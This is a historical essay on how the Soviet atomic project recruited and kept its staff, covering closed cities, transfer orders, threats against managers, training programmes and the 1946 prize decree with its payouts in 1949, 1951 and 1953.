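# How the Soviet Atomic Project Was Staffed: Closed Cities, Privileges and Coercion, and What They Imply for a Frontier AI Project

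## The Soviet bomb project and the people it needed

The Soviet atomic project, the state programme that built the Soviet Union's first nuclear weapons, began on a small scale during the Second World War and became the government's first priority after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. It produced a plutonium bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen device in 1953. Guth, Luescher and Richers (2018) write that the project drew on Soviet nuclear physics, the expertise of captive German scientists, intelligence about the American bomb, the country's arms industry, and the Gulag prison camps. Some people came gladly. Many came because the state sent them, and at first more than half of the builders were prisoners or others held against their will.

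Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, approved the main decisions himself. Lavrenty Beria, who had run the security services since 1938, directed the project for him. These services were the police and intelligence bodies, renamed several times as the NKVD, MVD, MGB and KGB. Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist from Leningrad, was the project's scientific head. Yuli Khariton, a physicist who studied explosions, was chief designer of the bombs. Boris Vannikov, the wartime commissar of munitions, ran the agency that managed the laboratories and plants. His first deputy was Avraami Zavenyagin, an industrial manager and deputy head of the NKVD.

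### From one laboratory to the hydrogen device

The programme started with a short order from the State Defense Committee, the Soviet war cabinet. Stalin, its chairman, signed *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) on 28 September. The order required the Academy of Sciences to resume its research on uranium fission, set up a special laboratory, and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Kurchatov took over the scientific work in February 1943. His group moved to Moscow and became Laboratory No. 2. It had been in Kazan, where its parent institute had been evacuated from besieged Leningrad.

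For almost three years the project remained small. *The Staffing Issue of the Soviet Atomic Project* (Mel'nikova, 2020), an archival study, describes the leadership as cautious because nobody could guarantee a result. A laboratory building experimental equipment for separating uranium isotopes waited half a year for ten skilled workers, and got them only after Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, wrote a special letter. Beria became the project's overseer in mid-1944, and the plans grew. Laboratory No. 2 was to have 855 staff in 1945, over 600 more than the year before. The laboratory's papers from these months are full of complaints that other institutions had not sent the specialists it needed.

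Hiroshima changed this within two weeks. On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed the State Defense Committee (1945) decree creating the Special Committee, a nine-man body under Beria with authority over all work on atomic energy, from uranium prospecting to the bomb. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were the only physicists among the nine. The same decree set up the First Chief Directorate, under Vannikov, as the committee's executive agency.

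In April 1946 the government founded KB-11, the design bureau for the bomb, at the settlement of Sarov. A resolution of June 1946, printed in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* (Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov), gave Khariton's bureau until 1 January 1948 to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing. The schedule was short because the designers had intelligence on the American bomb and orders to copy it closely. They still missed the date by twenty months, testing the bomb on 29 August 1949 near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Much of the delay came from making the plutonium. The first production reactor, in the Urals, reached its design power only in June 1948, and the plutonium parts for the bomb were not ready until August 1949.

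After the first test, the leadership wanted to produce bombs in series. A government plan of October 1949 set a target of 153 bombs by the end of 1954, which required more mines and reactors, and many more people to run them. Stalin died in March 1953. On 26 June his successors arrested Beria, abolished the Special Committee and gave its work to a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building (a cover name). The designers tested the first Soviet hydrogen device less than seven weeks later, on 12 August. That test is weak evidence about how the project would have fared without Beria, because the device was virtually complete when he was arrested.

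### Who gave the orders

The formal chain of command was short. The Special Committee answered only to Stalin, and the First Chief Directorate carried out the committee's decisions. A Second Chief Directorate later took over uranium mining. The State Defense Committee's decree of August 1945 denied all outside organisations and individuals "any right whatsoever to interfere" in the First Chief Directorate's affairs or to ask for information about them. It also exempted the directorate from registering its staff with the financial authorities, so the usual control on how many people an agency could employ did not apply.

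*Components of Success of the Soviet Atomic Project* (Artemov, 2020) describes how this worked from day to day. Beria took strategic questions to Stalin in person and afterwards wrote on the papers that Comrade Stalin agreed. Everything else went out as government resolutions, which Stalin approved in batches by signing a covering sheet. More than a thousand resolutions were issued between September 1945 and August 1949, and Artemov reasonably concludes that Stalin cannot have examined each one in detail. Stalin left operations to Beria but made the final decisions on strategy.

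Other ministries could do little to resist the committee. In September 1948 the First Chief Directorate wanted a site for a uranium metal plant, and the committee gave it a half-built car factory in Novosibirsk on which the motor industry ministry had already spent 60 million roubles. Nobody had told the ministry that the transfer was being discussed. The committee could use the same authority to demand workers from other ministries, though it did not always get them.

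Beria and several other members of the committee were also responsible for the rest of the economy, and Artemov thinks this led them to refuse some of what the atomic managers asked for. His best evidence comes from Zavenyagin, who told a party meeting in July 1953 that Beria used to reject requests for new construction with a curse and an order to stay within the five-year plan. The meeting had been called to denounce Beria, which makes the complaint somewhat less reliable.

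### The security services as manager and supervisor

The security police did much of the managing in the atomic project, as well as watching the managers as they did in most Soviet industries. Former NKVD officers staffed the First Chief Directorate's personnel department, and Mel'nikova notes that until 1951 the deputy head for personnel was always an NKVD general. The Ministry of Internal Affairs built the plants through its construction agency, Glavpromstroi, which could draw on the camps for labour. The security services also had their own laboratories. According to Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, the institute that developed the technology for producing and processing plutonium began in 1944 as an NKVD establishment, and the wider project took it over only in October 1945. Bukharin attributes the security services' large role partly to secrecy, but also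 to their money, materials and prisoners, and to their managers' reputation for getting things done.

The same services also supervised the project. The Ministry of State Security vetted candidates, and its officers guarded the sites and read the mail. Above them were the plenipotentiaries of the Council of Ministers, state security officers and generals whom the government posted to the main plants and institutes and to the ministries that supplied them. They reported personally to Beria, as Stalin's deputy in the government, and so bypassed both the local director and Vannikov's directorate. Artemov (2019) writes in *Mobilizations and Competition in the Soviet Nuclear Project* that this put one man in charge of both management and oversight, which had not happened before in Soviet economic practice and did not happen again. A director or scientist could therefore hardly appeal to the police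 against the project's managers, or to the managers against the police, because both answered to Beria. Stalin's successors abolished the plenipotentiaries along with the Special Committee.

### Closed cities

The most sensitive work took place in closed cities. These were fenced, guarded towns left off public maps, and people needed permission to enter or leave. Bukharin counts ten in the nuclear complex, seven of them founded by 1953. The builders put them in thick forest deep inside the country, partly to hide them and partly to help them survive an atomic attack. In open documents, officials referred to each city by the name of a nearby town and a number. Sarov was Arzamas-16, and the plutonium town in the Urals, now Ozersk, was Chelyabinsk-40.

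A closed city had several rings of control. At Sarov, a double fence enclosed 232 square kilometres containing the town, woodland and several technical areas, each with its own fences and armed patrols. In a further zone outside the fence, inhabitants needed permits and visitors could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms. Residents signed a pledge not to reveal the city's location, or even the names of nearby rivers and lakes. In the early years they could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. These controls kept foreign spies out, but they also kept staff from leaving and cut them off from other employers.

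### The kinds of labour

"The atomic project's workforce" is a loose phrase for groups that had little in common beyond the secrecy.

- **Leading scientists** were few and hard to replace. Kurchatov and his colleagues picked them by name, and recruiters mostly tried persuasion first.
- **Engineers and managers** came largely from the war industries. The state treated senior managers much as it treated men liable for military service.
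- **Plant operators** ran the reactors and the chemical works. Many were very young: the directorate took whole graduating classes from technical and trade schools. Artemov and Vodichev (2023), in *Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project*, a review of Mel'nikova's later book on the subject, report that women made up as much as a third of the staff at the main plants, and a majority in the hazardous work of separating plutonium from irradiated uranium.
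- **Builders** were prisoners, conscript soldiers and hired workers. Managers found that prisoners dug foundations and laid roads well enough but did badly at more complex construction, and over time they brought in more soldiers.
- **Miners** dug the uranium, most of it outside the Soviet Union. By Artemov's estimate, mines in Eastern Europe supplied 80 per cent of the project's raw material, and many of the people in them were prisoners of war, deportees or political convicts.
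- **Captive specialists** were German scientists and engineers brought east after the war, about 250 of them, and arrested Soviet scientists who worked under guard. In the institutes that the Ministry of Internal Affairs ran for this purpose, prisoners and prisoners of war came to no more than 5 per cent of the scientific and technical staff working on atomic subjects.

The project needed far more people to build its plants than to do its research. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the weapons institute in Sarov and writes with open pride in it, puts the research staff of KB-11 in 1947 at 36 people, with another 86 engineers and technicians. Building the plutonium works at Chelyabinsk-40 took 45,000 people. Coercion was heaviest in the largest groups, where individuals were easiest to replace, so a statement about how "the project" treated its people may be true of the miners but not of the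 theorists.

### How many people

Historians give totals that seem to contradict one another until one looks at who is in them.

| Date | People | Population counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1946 | 17,500 | On the First Chief Directorate's books six months after its creation | Mel'nikova |
| 1951 | 63,208 | "Worked on the Atomic Project"; 5,863 had higher education | Chernyshev |
| Early 1950s | 145,000 | Enterprises and organisations of the First and Second Chief Directorates | Artemov |
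| Early 1950s | 190,000 | Uranium mines and ore mills in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland | Artemov |
| Early 1950s | 260,000 | Glavpromstroi: prisoners, soldier builders and hired workers, most of them former prisoners | Artemov |
| 1953 | About 600,000 | The new Ministry of Medium Machine Building | Mel'nikova |
| Mid-1950s | Over 700,000 | The nuclear industry with its builders, without occasional suppliers | Artemov and Vodichev |

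These counts cover different populations, so treating the rise from 17,500 to 600,000 as growth would greatly exaggerate how fast the atomic agency hired. The 17,500 figure leaves out most of the builders and miners. Artemov's three figures add up to 595,000, close to the ministry's 600,000, but the match may be a coincidence, since neither historian says that the two totals cover the same people. Chernyshev does not define his figure of 63,208, which must omit a good part of what Artemov counts under the two directorates. It is useful mainly for the share with higher education, about 9 per cent. None of the totals includes the staff of supplier factories in other ministries, whom Artemov puts in the hundreds of thousands but could not count.

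### Why people were scarce

The shortage was worst among the most highly trained specialists. Chernyshev counts just over 340 physicists at the country's main physics institutes at the end of 1945, about 140 of whom worked on nuclear questions, and just over 100 people at the institutes that studied radioactive materials. He puts the American project at 1,200 specialists from all over the world. The government was partly responsible for the gap, because before the war officials had regarded nuclear physics as cut off from practical life and useless to the state, and universities trained few people in it.

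The war made matters worse by killing many of the young men who would have been students or junior engineers in 1945 and scattering others across the army and the evacuated institutes. Recruiters searched the fronts for former physics students of Moscow University and sent those they found back to the department of nuclear physics to retrain. New courses came too late for the first bomb. The government ordered training in nuclear physics in February 1945 and created special faculties from that December, but the directorate's yearly intake of graduates had reached only 760 by 1949, the year of the test. Until then, the project had to take almost every qualified person from an existing job, usually in a factory or institute that was trying to rebuild after the war and did not want to lose its best people.

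Because the project was secret, the directorate could not advertise for staff, name the work or the town, or explain to a good engineer in Leningrad why he should want to go there. It relied on regional Communist Party committees to find people. Mel'nikova found that these committees knew so little about the purpose of the recruitment that they often had to write to Moscow to ask where to send the specialists they had chosen.

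## Transfer orders and threats: recruiting specialists and managers

The atomic project took people from their jobs by transfer order, a state or party decision that moved a named individual or a quota of workers. Until August 1945, other agencies often refused or stalled. Afterwards the orders usually worked, although factories, cities and the people themselves still resisted, sometimes successfully.

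### Hiring through acquaintances, 1943–45

Kurchatov filled Laboratory No. 2 with people whom he or his colleagues already knew. The order of 14 August 1943 that named the laboratory's first staff lists eleven people, including Kurchatov, all from the Leningrad institute where he had worked before the war (D'yakov 2013). Recruiting even one of them could be slow. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, had written to the government from the army urging it to start work on an atomic bomb. In June 1942 a commission recalled him from service, but only until the end of the year, and the institute's director had to ask again for his full release.

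For people outside this circle, Kurchatov went to Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy head of government who oversaw the project day to day. He asked for particular people, even when he needed engineers or workers. Pervukhin passed the requests on, and Mel'nikova found that many agencies replied that a transfer was "not possible" because it would disrupt their own work. Pervukhin then drafted State Defense Committee orders, which Molotov signed. Each covered several dozen specialists, but during the war even these orders did not always work. The ten skilled workers, for example, took half a year to arrive, although Kurchatov, Pervukhin and two other leaders of the project complained repeatedly. Meanwhile the laboratories relied on part-timers and people on temporary contracts.

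The plans grew when Beria became overseer, but Laboratory No. 2 still could not fill its planned 855 posts. Beria already controlled the police and, according to the memoirs of the intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov, his secretariat had collected personal files on the scientists connected with uranium. Neither was enough to recruit several hundred people while Stalin still regarded the project as a gamble and the war industries needed the same workers. Mel'nikova concludes that large-scale recruitment became possible only after August 1945, when the bomb had become a priority with its own governing bodies.

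### Quotas and vetting after August 1945

Under the new system, recruitment started with a request from a laboratory or plant, which named any leading specialists it needed. For everyone else, it sent the First Chief Directorate a list of trades and numbers. The Secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee, acting for the Special Committee, then divided the numbers among ministries and regional party committees. Local officials had to pick skilled, disciplined people with nothing compromising in their pasts, and they answered personally for everyone they recommended. The security services checked the candidates, and the directorate's own personnel officers made the final selection.

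The directorate could also send recruiters to choose staff themselves. A recruiter had to go through the region's first party secretary, who called in the factory directors and told them to hand over anyone the recruiter picked. The recruiter then went from factory to factory, drawing up lists of names that the directorate used to staff several sites.

The security check relied on questionnaires about each candidate's work, family and politics. Personnel officers preferred members of the party and its youth league. In the late 1940s, during the official campaign against "rootless cosmopolitans", many of them also treated being Jewish as a sign of disloyalty. But the project's leaders made the final decision if the personnel department, the party and the police disagreed. Artemov and Vodichev report that when the leaders really needed someone, they overlooked his ethnic origin, relatives in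 the camps or abroad, and even a criminal record. The rules therefore most affected people the project thought it could replace.

### Training new specialists

Vannikov had been a munitions minister and knew that these transfers harmed the factories. He called them "the robbery of industry", as M. E. Ershov recalled in his memoirs. The transfers also brought in people who knew nothing about reactors or plutonium. The quickest remedy was a course of one to three months at a research institute, where engineers and chemists bound for the new plants often learned a process from the scientists still developing it. They took an examination at the end. Vannikov and his deputies attended weekly seminars on nuclear physics at Laboratory No. 2, which they found difficult.

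As a longer-term remedy, the government chose 18 universities and institutes between 1946 and 1949 to train specialists for the directorate. Waiting five years for the first graduates would have been too slow, so the new faculties opened with students in every year of the course. Administrators filled the upper years by transferring the best students from other faculties and cities, sometimes without their consent. Former students recalled that the stipend, a quarter higher than normal, reconciled them to a transfer they had not wanted.

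In 1946 and 1947, the Ministry of Higher Education still missed its targets for physicists and radiochemists by 55 per cent, according to Mel'nikova's study of the universities. There were too few able candidates for the upper years, and the courses were hard. Only 40 per cent of the first students to enter Moscow University's physical-technical faculty graduated. The ministry also diverted some graduates to other employers without asking the directorate, until Beria pressured it.

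Political vetting made the shortage worse by turning away promising young physicists in the same years that the state was ordering reluctant engineers out of their jobs. In some years the authorities rejected up to a quarter of the graduates because of their health or their biographies. A student could fail for having a convicted relative or having lived under German occupation. Jews made up 44 per cent of the graduates of Moscow University's two physics faculties in 1946 and 6.7 per cent in 1949. Mel'nikova attributes the fall to the campaign against cosmopolitans and thinks that, where students were concerned, ideology outweighed the project's need for people.

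The training system began with about ten graduates in 1945 but had produced more than 2,700 specialists by 1951. Mel'nikova also reports that the number of nuclear physicists doubled in the directorate's first five years. These graduates were easier to recruit than established engineers, because the state already assigned every graduate to a first job and nobody had to take them from a factory. Evgeny Avrorin, later the scientific head of the second Soviet weapons institute, recalled that after he graduated from Moscow University, he was simply told to report to a Comrade Khmelevtsev. Khmelevtsev worked in personnel at KB-11, and Avrorin ended up in Sarov.

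### How factories and cities held on to their people

Factory directors could hardly refuse to give the First Chief Directorate their staff, but they could hide their best people and offer recruiters the ones they wanted to be rid of. Some delayed the transfers or sent fewer people than they owed, and others wrote to Moscow asking for a smaller quota or none. Mel'nikova found these tactics in the files of party committees in the Urals, where several of the new plants needed staff.

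The best-documented dispute ended in a compromise. In November 1946 the Council of Ministers ordered Leningrad's city government to move 500 skilled workers from local industry and producers' cooperatives to Elektrosila, a large electrical engineering works. M. V. Basov, a deputy head of the city government, wrote to Beria asking him to reconsider. He said that most of the workers were tailors, textile workers and shoemakers, who would be no use at Elektrosila without retraining, and that a recent government decree forbade taking labour from local cooperatives and industry. He offered the city's help in finding 500 people among demobilised soldiers and residents without jobs. Basov then won over the head of the Russian republic's government, who sent Beria a letter with the same arguments.

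Beria agreed that Elektrosila would take 500 people who were not working and train them itself. Mel'nikova mentions similar episodes and says the directorate gave way when an employer had good economic reasons and, above all, could suggest another way to fill the places. The concession in Leningrad was small, because the shoemakers would have needed retraining too. The case is good evidence that Beria would listen to a practical argument, but much weaker evidence that a city could have kept 500 experienced electrical fitters whom the project wanted.

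### Who could refuse

People who did not want to go asked their own bosses or the regional party committee to intervene, or used personal connections. Some never left for the site, or claimed to have lost their assignment papers. Mel'nikova compared memoirs with archival files and concluded that a person could refuse atomic work without being punished. Success depended on how much the project needed him, whether it could find an equally good replacement, and how hard he was prepared to fight. The refusals that ended well followed a formal complaint to Stalin, Beria or Georgy Malenkov, another member of the Special Committee.

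It is less clear who had this freedom. Mel'nikova writes in her 2020 article that it did not extend to rank-and-file staff, but that the committee and the directorate took note of whether candidates for senior posts wanted the work. Yet Artemov and Vodichev, summarising her later book, describe many people who evaded the mass call-ups of ordinary workers and middle managers without consequences. Recruiters had a practical reason to let them go, because they believed willing people worked harder.

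Mel'nikova's work on training also describes teenagers, who had no standing, being recruited to technical schools in the closed cities with the promise that they could study any subject they liked. They discovered on arrival that this was untrue, when they were already inside the fence and could not leave. Some refused to study. The most persistent wrote to Stalin or Beria and got out. So rank cannot have been strictly necessary for getting out, and it may have mattered mainly because senior people knew how to make a complaint that somebody would read.

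A sympathetic official could perhaps also help a specialist avoid a transfer. Mikheev and Bedel (2024), in *Specifics of Staffing of the Soviet Joint Stock Company "Wismut"*, publish letters about a call-up of mining engineers and geologists in Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1949. The party's city committee chose the specialists for Wismut, the Soviet company that mined uranium in East Germany. That autumn the directorate asked whether one of them was suitable, since his otherwise good reference mentioned minor faults, and the committee withdrew him. Mikheev and Bedel hypothesize that a few mild criticisms in a reference may have been a way to get someone out of the draft, but the letters are equally consistent with ordinary bureaucratic caution.

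Others had no such luck. Mikhail Gladyshev worked at NII-9, the Moscow institute that developed the plutonium process, and the directorate wanted him for Chelyabinsk-40. He asked the institute's party organiser for support, but the organiser told him he would lose his party membership and his job if he refused. Gladyshev wrote in his memoirs that he had to give in and leave Moscow "forever". He later became chief engineer of the plutonium separation works. The threat was enough without prison, because a specialist expelled from the party and dismissed from a secret institute had few places to go. In economic terms, the organiser had made Gladyshev's outside option (the best alternative open to him) much worse.

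Artemov writes that the project's managers could obtain anyone they wanted, while Mel'nikova challenges the common belief that their power to mobilise people was unlimited. These positions are closer than they sound, because the people who escaped recruitment were mostly those the project could spare. Recruiters promised scientists better conditions and sometimes a return to their old work in a year or two, though such returns were rare. When the project could not do without a particular person, it stopped persuading and issued a mobilisation order. Nobody knows what proportion of reluctant candidates escaped, since someone who gave in after one conversation, as Gladyshev did, was unlikely to leave a complaint in the archives.

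### Managers

Senior managers had less room to object. Artemov writes that the state simply notified them of the transfer and gave them no chance to decline. His main example comes from the memoirs of Efim Slavsky, a deputy minister of non-ferrous metallurgy who later ran the whole nuclear industry as minister. Zavenyagin told Slavsky that the First Chief Directorate was about to mobilise him. Slavsky did not want to move and told his minister, who hurried to Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy head of government responsible for the ministry. Mikoyan told the minister not to worry, because nobody would issue such a decision without asking Mikoyan first. The decision came out without anyone asking him, and Mikoyan said that no one was now going to go to Stalin to have it cancelled.

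This is hard to reconcile with Mel'nikova's statement that the committee paid attention to whether senior candidates wanted the job. Perhaps the committee noted a man's reluctance but overrode it if it needed him enough. Turning to Mikoyan for protection may also have counted against Slavsky. The successful complaints in Mel'nikova's files went straight to the men who controlled the project, whereas Mikoyan did not sit on the Special Committee and was unwilling to reopen a decision Stalin had approved.

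Slavsky was soon doing the same to others. Boris Brokhovich, who became director of the first reactor plant at Chelyabinsk-40, described in his memoirs how Slavsky recruited him. Slavsky first told him that he had landed in paradise and would spend three months at a time resting in the Crimea and the Caucasus if he worked properly. When Brokhovich still tried to decline, Slavsky lost his temper and shouted, "You'll work all the same. We'll take you there under guard."

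Managers had good reasons for wanting to stay away. Several organisations often competed to solve the same problem, and the head of the losing one could lose his post. The director of an artillery factory in Gorky lost his when a Leningrad works built better machines for enriching uranium. Even a manager who made no visible mistakes could be demoted or given extra duties without warning. Leaving was also hard. People in the project said it cost a rouble to get in and two to get out, and for a senior man resigning meant at best the end of his career.

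### Warnings and prosecutions

Managers worked under an explicit threat of arrest, which the state sometimes carried out. When a factory supplied a faulty valve for a vacuum pump at a uranium enrichment plant, the factory's managers went on trial and the ministry official above them lost his job. Artemov explains that the Special Committee treated bad deliveries as sabotage because Soviet suppliers were used to missing deadlines and ignoring specifications, and ordinary penalties had not stopped them.

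The largest purge was of geologists. The Ministry of Geology had spread its search for uranium across the country and spent too long on preliminary surveys, so proven reserves grew more slowly than the plan required. In April 1949 the government accused the ministry of "political and organisational errors". The minister and his first deputy lost their posts, and some of their senior officials and leading specialists faced criminal charges for allegedly misdirecting the search on purpose. The country had trained too few uranium geologists, so the prosecutions worsened an existing shortage.

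Artemov nevertheless judges, in both his 2020 article and his earlier one, that managers were rarely prosecuted, mainly as an example to the rest, and that most failures ended in a summons to Moscow and a frightening conversation. These conversations are known largely from memoirs, several published in the 1990s, so the wording that follows is approximate. The evidence for the dismissals and charges at the geology ministry is stronger because it comes from published government documents.

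Slavsky went through one such meeting before his transfer, when his ministry was responsible for supplying very pure graphite for the first reactors. The factory decided that the required purity was unattainable and began delivering substandard graphite, which put the whole plutonium programme at risk. The Special Committee called in those responsible. Slavsky recalled that they came out feeling newly born, as if they had been standing on a chair with nooses around their necks and someone had taken them off. They then went to the factory and, in his words, staged a "pogrom". The official report to the committee referred to organisational and technical measures. The factory soon produced graphite of the required quality.

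Beria warned Nikolai Pavlov, a general and deputy head of the First Chief Directorate, over slow production of lithium deuteride, the fuel for the hydrogen bomb. Pavlov had to choose between adapting an existing installation with a low output and waiting for a better process that still needed development. He chose the existing installation, which seemed safer, because he was afraid of missing the deadline, but production grew too slowly. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Beria told him that he had lost his Bolshevik sharpness and would not be punished for now, but should remember that "we have plenty of room in prison". Pavlov switched to the better process, which was soon running.

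The best evidence on what threats could achieve comes from the gaseous diffusion plant in the Urals, which was meant to enrich uranium for bombs. The state had spent billions of roubles on it, but in 1949 it was failing to reach the required enrichment. Beria came in September with Vannikov, Pervukhin and Kurchatov, and they questioned the managers and specialists one after another. Nobody could explain the fault. Andranik Petros'yants, who supervised uranium enrichment at the directorate, recalled that Beria closed the meeting by telling them that the country had given them everything they asked for and that they now had three months. If they failed, Beria said, they should "dry rusks", a Russian expression for preparing for prison.

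The plant reached its design capacity by the end of 1950, more than a year later, and Artemov records that those involved received many medals and prizes. He treats the episode as a successful use of pressure, but the government had also given the plant more resources and sent in new specialists, some of them German. The threat could make the men at the meeting work longer hours, but they did not know what was wrong with their machines, so the extra specialists probably helped at least as much.

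## Money, houses and honours: the reward decree of 1946

On the evening of 25 January 1946, Stalin met Kurchatov in the Kremlin for an hour, with Molotov and Beria present. Kurchatov recorded the conversation in private notes, published in English as *Notes on the discussion* (1946). Stalin thought scientists were so modest that they never noticed how badly they lived. He said the country had suffered greatly, but the state could still let several thousand people live well and several thousand "better than very well", with their own cars and dachas (country houses). He also spoke of prizes for great deeds, such as solving "our problem". A second translation, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov* (1946), has the same wording on rewards, but the two translations contradict each other on whether Stalin wanted the work done quickly.

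Stalin's goodwill towards scientists had limits. Someone at the meeting, unnamed in the notes, doubted whether Kapitsa, Abram Alikhanov and two other eminent physicists were working for the good of the motherland. Eight years later the state gave Alikhanov 300,000 roubles and a dacha as a reward for building a reactor.

### Salaries

The government raised scientists' salaries across the country that spring. Engineers and office staff in the atomic project earned more than they would have in ordinary enterprises, and almost everyone received supplements and regular bonuses, as Artemov describes in his 2020 article. He gives the example of Boris Litvinov, later a chief designer of nuclear charges, who came to KB-11 as a student on a work placement. The bureau paid him a laboratory assistant's 1,000 roubles a month plus 75 per cent. That was the minimum for its research staff and almost three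 times the national average wage.

Pay and housing mattered most to the rank and file. Artemov cites a retrospective survey of people the project had brought to one closed city in those years. Three quarters had expected much better housing, 70 per cent good pay and supplies, and only 36 per cent interesting work. People can misremember their motives, but they are more likely to exaggerate their interest in the work than in housing.

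The atomic project's large prizes for individual scientists were unusual in the Soviet Union. *Salaries in Science*, a study of Soviet pay policy, concludes that the state mainly supported research teams and organisations, and that its attempts to make individual scientists more productive were "punitive" rather than "incentive".

### A price list for discoveries

On 21 March 1946 the Council of Ministers issued secret decree No. 627-258, which created five classes of prize for atomic work. The economist Alexander Kozlov describes its terms in *Bonuses for Scientific Work on Special Government Assignments* (2024). For each class, the government listed the results that would earn the prize and fixed a sum for the person who led the work.

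The table gives some of these results and converts the sums into years of an average worker's pay, assuming a postwar wage of 600 roubles a month. That figure comes from an article on the history website Brewminate, and Artemov's comparison for KB-11 implies a similar wage.

| Prize | Leader's sum (roubles) | Years of average pay | House or dacha | Some of the results that earned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
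| First | 1,000,000 | 139 | Both, furnished | A tested atomic bomb; an industrial method of making plutonium or uranium-235; a proven defence against atomic bombs |
| Second | 700,000 | 97 | One or the other, furnished | The design of a plutonium plant; a process for extracting the plutonium; industrial production of pure uranium metal |
| Third | 500,000 | 69 | Dacha | A protective coating for uranium rods; industrial production of pure graphite; a system for protecting workers at atomic installations |
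| Fourth | 250,000 | 35 | None | A tested design for a main part of the bomb; remote control of an atomic plant |
| Fifth | 100,000 | 14 | None | A laboratory instrument; a suggestion that greatly simplified work at a plant |

The leader's main collaborators, usually three to five people, shared a sum half the size of his. Everyone else who had worked on the result shared the same amount again. The awards for a tested bomb therefore totalled two million roubles.

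Leaders in every class received the title of Stalin Prize laureate, which winners of the state's main public award for science also held. They could expect a state order or, at the top of the scale, the title Hero of Socialist Labour. Winners in the highest classes also received a car, and a double salary for as long as they worked in the field. The state would pay for winners' children to attend any school or university in the country. Winners and their spouses could travel free by train, boat and plane within the Soviet Union for life, as could their children until they came of age.

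Several of these things were hard to get even for people with money. A Pobeda, one of the two new car models Stalin allowed private citizens to buy, cost 16,000 roubles according to Brewminate. That was more than two years' average pay, and the factories made very few. Artemov notes that the project's leading figures could also use special shops closed to the public, which gave them goods to spend their prize money on.

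The decree was also unusual in setting the reward for each result in advance. For other state prizes, candidates knew only the broad field and competed with work of their own choosing. Under the atomic decree, a chemist knew exactly what he would get for a factory process for pure graphite. The state could also pay 10 to 50 per cent of a prize before the final decision, and did so when a result was already in practical use. Officials showed the decree only to people in organisations that were working on the project or might join it, and only the parts that concerned them, so it could not attract outsiders as a public prize can.

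Kozlov sees the prizes as part of a post-war move from forced labour towards incentives. He infers that they motivated people because the government announced them in 1946 and the successful test followed in 1949. This sequence is weak evidence, since the same people were also working under threat and nobody can now separate the effects of money and fear. For example, bad deliveries of graphite had brought Slavsky and his colleagues before the Special Committee, while the decree offered 500,000 roubles for a process that worked.

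Supplier factories had some room to bargain for rewards. Artemov writes in his 2019 article that they could not refuse an atomic order, but they could ask for more equipment, materials and staff, and for higher pay rates, housing and scarce food and goods for their workers. The project's managers were generous, but they tied every bonus to a particular task and specified the quantity and quality they wanted in as much detail as they could.

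### The promised trips abroad

The decree also offered working trips abroad of three to six months. A first-prize leader could go every three years and a second-prize leader every five, while some winners lower down could go only once. Kozlov remarks that this could be an incentive only in a country as closed as the Soviet Union was then.

The state probably never kept its promise of foreign trips. Kozlov describes the 1949 awards in detail, down to the makes of the cars, but mentions no foreign trips for that year, 1951 or 1953. This does not prove that nobody went, but the security services hardly let the bomb designers out of Sarov, let alone out of the country. That restriction also made free travel within the Soviet Union worth much less to them than to an ordinary citizen.

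### Who received what in 1949

The government paid out two months after the first test, under decree No. 5070-1944 of 29 October 1949. (Kozlov once gives the date as 26 October, but his citation of the published text gives the 29th.) The decree awarded 54 Stalin Prizes to 177 people: 13 first-degree prizes to 39 people, 32 second-degree prizes to 113, and nine third-degree prizes to 25. The government set aside almost 16.5 million roubles for the awards, on top of what it had already paid.

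Kurchatov and Khariton each received a million roubles, a furnished house and a dacha. Kurchatov had already drawn 500,000 of his million. According to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare, Stalin had an eight-room house with marble fireplaces built for him at his laboratory in 1946.

Four men received 700,000 roubles each: Nikolai Dollezhal, who designed the first production reactor; Vitaly Khlopin, a radiochemist; Andrei Bochvar, a metallurgist; and Nikolaus Riehl, a captive German chemist who produced uranium metal. Dollezhal, Khlopin and Bochvar could each choose a house or a dacha. Nine others received a dacha, including Flerov, the physicist who had written to the government from the army. Kozlov names 14 people to whom the decree gave a house or dacha, and counts 12 cars. Stalin had spoken of several thousand people living "better than very well", but the largest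 rewards reached far fewer people than his remarks suggested.

The size of a cash award did not always match the title that came with it. Mikhail Sadovsky, an explosives specialist, and Lev Landau, a theorist who worked on the bomb reluctantly, both received 100,000 roubles, but Sadovsky became a laureate of the first degree and Landau of the second. R. S. Ambartsumyan also received 100,000, for the coating on the uranium fuel, but no laureate's title. Three men who received only 15,000 roubles each became laureates of the second degree. Kozlov does not explain these differences, and says that some of the circumstances behind the decisions lie outside his study.

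### The rounds of 1951 and 1953

Later decrees rewarded more people. The figures below come from Kozlov, who lists only declassified awards.

| Date | Main achievements | Prizes | Laureates | Money set aside for the awards (million roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 1949 | The first bomb and its plutonium | 54 | 177 | 16.5 |
| 6 December 1951 | Improved bombs; uranium-235; new uranium deposits | 54 | 390 | 6.9 |
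| 31 December 1953 | The hydrogen bomb and new atomic bombs | 52 | Over 400 | 10.3 |
| 31 December 1953 | A heavy-water reactor | 15 | 101 | 2.2 |

The money works out to about 93,000 roubles per laureate in 1949 and 18,000 in 1951. These averages are rough because some of the 1949 money went to people without a title, but the typical reward clearly shrank as the state spread it more widely. In 1951 it was still a large bonus, equal to about two and a half years of an average worker's pay.

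The 1951 awards went to some of the groups that Beria had recently frightened. The gaseous diffusion plant had 119 laureates, two years after he told its managers to prepare for prison. Ten people became laureates for finding uranium deposits, although the government had purged the geology ministry in 1949.

The largest prize that year went to Isaak Kikoin, the scientific head of the gaseous diffusion work. He received 500,000 roubles, a car, a furnished dacha and a double salary. The 1946 decree had promised a million roubles, and a house as well as a dacha, for an industrial method of separating uranium-235. Kozlov does not say why Kikoin got only half the money. The government may have counted earlier payments towards the prize, or it may have felt less obliged to keep its promises once it had the bomb.

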